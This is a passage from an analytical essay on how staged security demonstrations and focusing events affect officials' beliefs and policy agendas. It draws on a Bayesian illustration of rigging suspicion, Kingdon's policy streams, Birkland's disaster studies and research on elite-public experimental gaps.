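Here *p* is the initial belief (0.20), *s* is the suspected chance that staging guaranteed success, *a* is the success rate of an honest attack on a weak system (0.95), and *b* is the success rate of an honest attack on a strong one (0.10).

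| Suspected chance of rigging | Belief that the system is weak after a success |
|---|---|
| 0% | 70% |
| 10% | 56% |
| 25% | 43% |
| 50% | 31% |
| 100% | 20% |

Drama does not appear in the formula. It can make the observer pay attention and remember the attack, but it gives him no new reason to believe that the attack would have failed against a strong system. Even a technically perfect test, in which honest attacks always succeeded against weak systems and never against strong ones, would not help much. An observer with a 50% suspicion of staging would still be only 33% confident that the system was weak. If his suspicion fell to 10% and the attack stayed as it was, his confidence would rise to 56%. If a more theatrical performance raised his suspicion from 50% to 60%, his confidence would fall to 28%.

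Who controls the rules therefore matters more than how impressive the event is. Suspicion falls when someone with no stake in the result chooses the target, sets the conditions in advance and keeps the record. In the disputed Millennium Challenge exercise, the command that ran the controls also wanted its own concepts to succeed. Having the same organisers repeat a demonstration is a poor substitute for independent control. If the observer assumes that they rigged both attacks or neither, a second success raises his belief only from 31% to 32%. A success by a separate team that he fully trusts would raise it to about 81%.

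The last row of the table also covers scripted events, such as an invented blackout, which should not change anyone's estimate of how vulnerable the grid is. The players may still learn that nobody knows who is in charge, because that confusion was not scripted.

People do not calculate like this, and the illustration assumes that organisers are equally likely to cheat whether the system is weak or strong. It also covers only whether a weakness exists, not how much harm an enemy could do with it.

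### Problems, solutions and political openings

An official who is fully convinced may still do nothing. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon drew on 247 interviews about health and transport with people in and around the US federal government to study why governments take up some subjects and ignore others. He described three largely independent processes, which he called streams. In the first, people come to see a condition as a problem that the government should solve. In the second, specialists develop and revise solutions, often years before anybody wants them. The third is politics, which includes elections, changes of personnel, the public mood and pressure from organised groups.

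Major change becomes likely when the three streams come together during what Kingdon called a policy window. A window can open when a new administration takes office or a crisis occurs, and it usually closes quickly. He called people who keep a solution ready and attach it to a problem when a window opens "policy entrepreneurs." A staged demonstration mainly affects the first stream. It can persuade officials that a problem exists, but it does not supply a workable remedy or a majority, and the sponsors of the 2012 cybersecurity bill needed both.

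Kingdon also thought that a crisis rarely puts a subject on the agenda by itself. More often it reinforces a concern that people already have, or serves as an early warning that they take seriously only after something similar happens. Eligible Receiver, followed eight months later by the Solar Sunrise intrusions, closely fits the second pattern.

Thomas Birkland examined such events more systematically in *After Disaster* (1997), using earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. He found that a disaster's effect on Congress depended heavily on whether an organised group of specialists was ready to use it. For earthquakes, scientists and engineers formed such a group and pressed for research and safer buildings. Hurricanes caused great damage but had no comparable group at the time, and Congress focused mostly on relief for the victims. After the tanker *Exxon Valdez* ran aground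 in Alaska in March 1989, legislators already had drafts to work from, and Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act within seventeen months, ending a deadlock over oil spill liability that had lasted more than a decade.

Part of Birkland's definition of a focusing event is that the public and policymakers learn of it at almost the same time. Officials then know that voters, journalists and opponents are also aware of the event, and that they will have to answer for doing nothing. A closed demonstration doesn't create this pressure, because an official can be badly frightened by it and still drop the matter within days without anybody outside the room knowing.

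### Students, ministers and famous cases

In the vividness meta-analysis, 81% of the experiments used students. Ministers differ from students in ways that could make a demonstration more or less effective. They have staff who can check the result, experience of being lobbied, and careers that depend on the consequences. They may also see their own organisation fail, which is a much stronger stimulus than a photograph beside a paragraph of text.

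Some evidence suggests that the gap is small. Cruz found effects of about the same size in ordinary Chileans as in politicians. Joshua Kertzer compared the results of experiments run on both political elites and the public, and found a significant difference in only 19 of 162 comparisons. But Guntermann and Lenz (2022), in *Replication of "Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior" by Joshua Kertzer*, warned that many of those experiments may not have influenced either group. If both groups ignored a message, their similar results wouldn't show whether they would respond alike to an effective one.

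The historical cases are also a biased sample, because people tend to remember and write about demonstrations that seemed to change something. Hamre's conversion is famous partly because he had the power to act and a task force followed. Other cases are remembered for scandal, as Millennium Challenge is for the charge that it was rigged. The share of well-known demonstrations that led to lasting change is therefore a misleading estimate of how often the method works.

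A fair test would start with every demonstration given to a certain kind of official over several years, including the dull and unsuccessful ones, and check later what each had changed. It would also need similar dangers that nobody demonstrated, to show what would have happened without a demonstration. Birkland could study disasters in roughly this way because earthquakes and oil spills leave records whether or not Congress reacts, but nobody keeps a comparable list of closed briefings.
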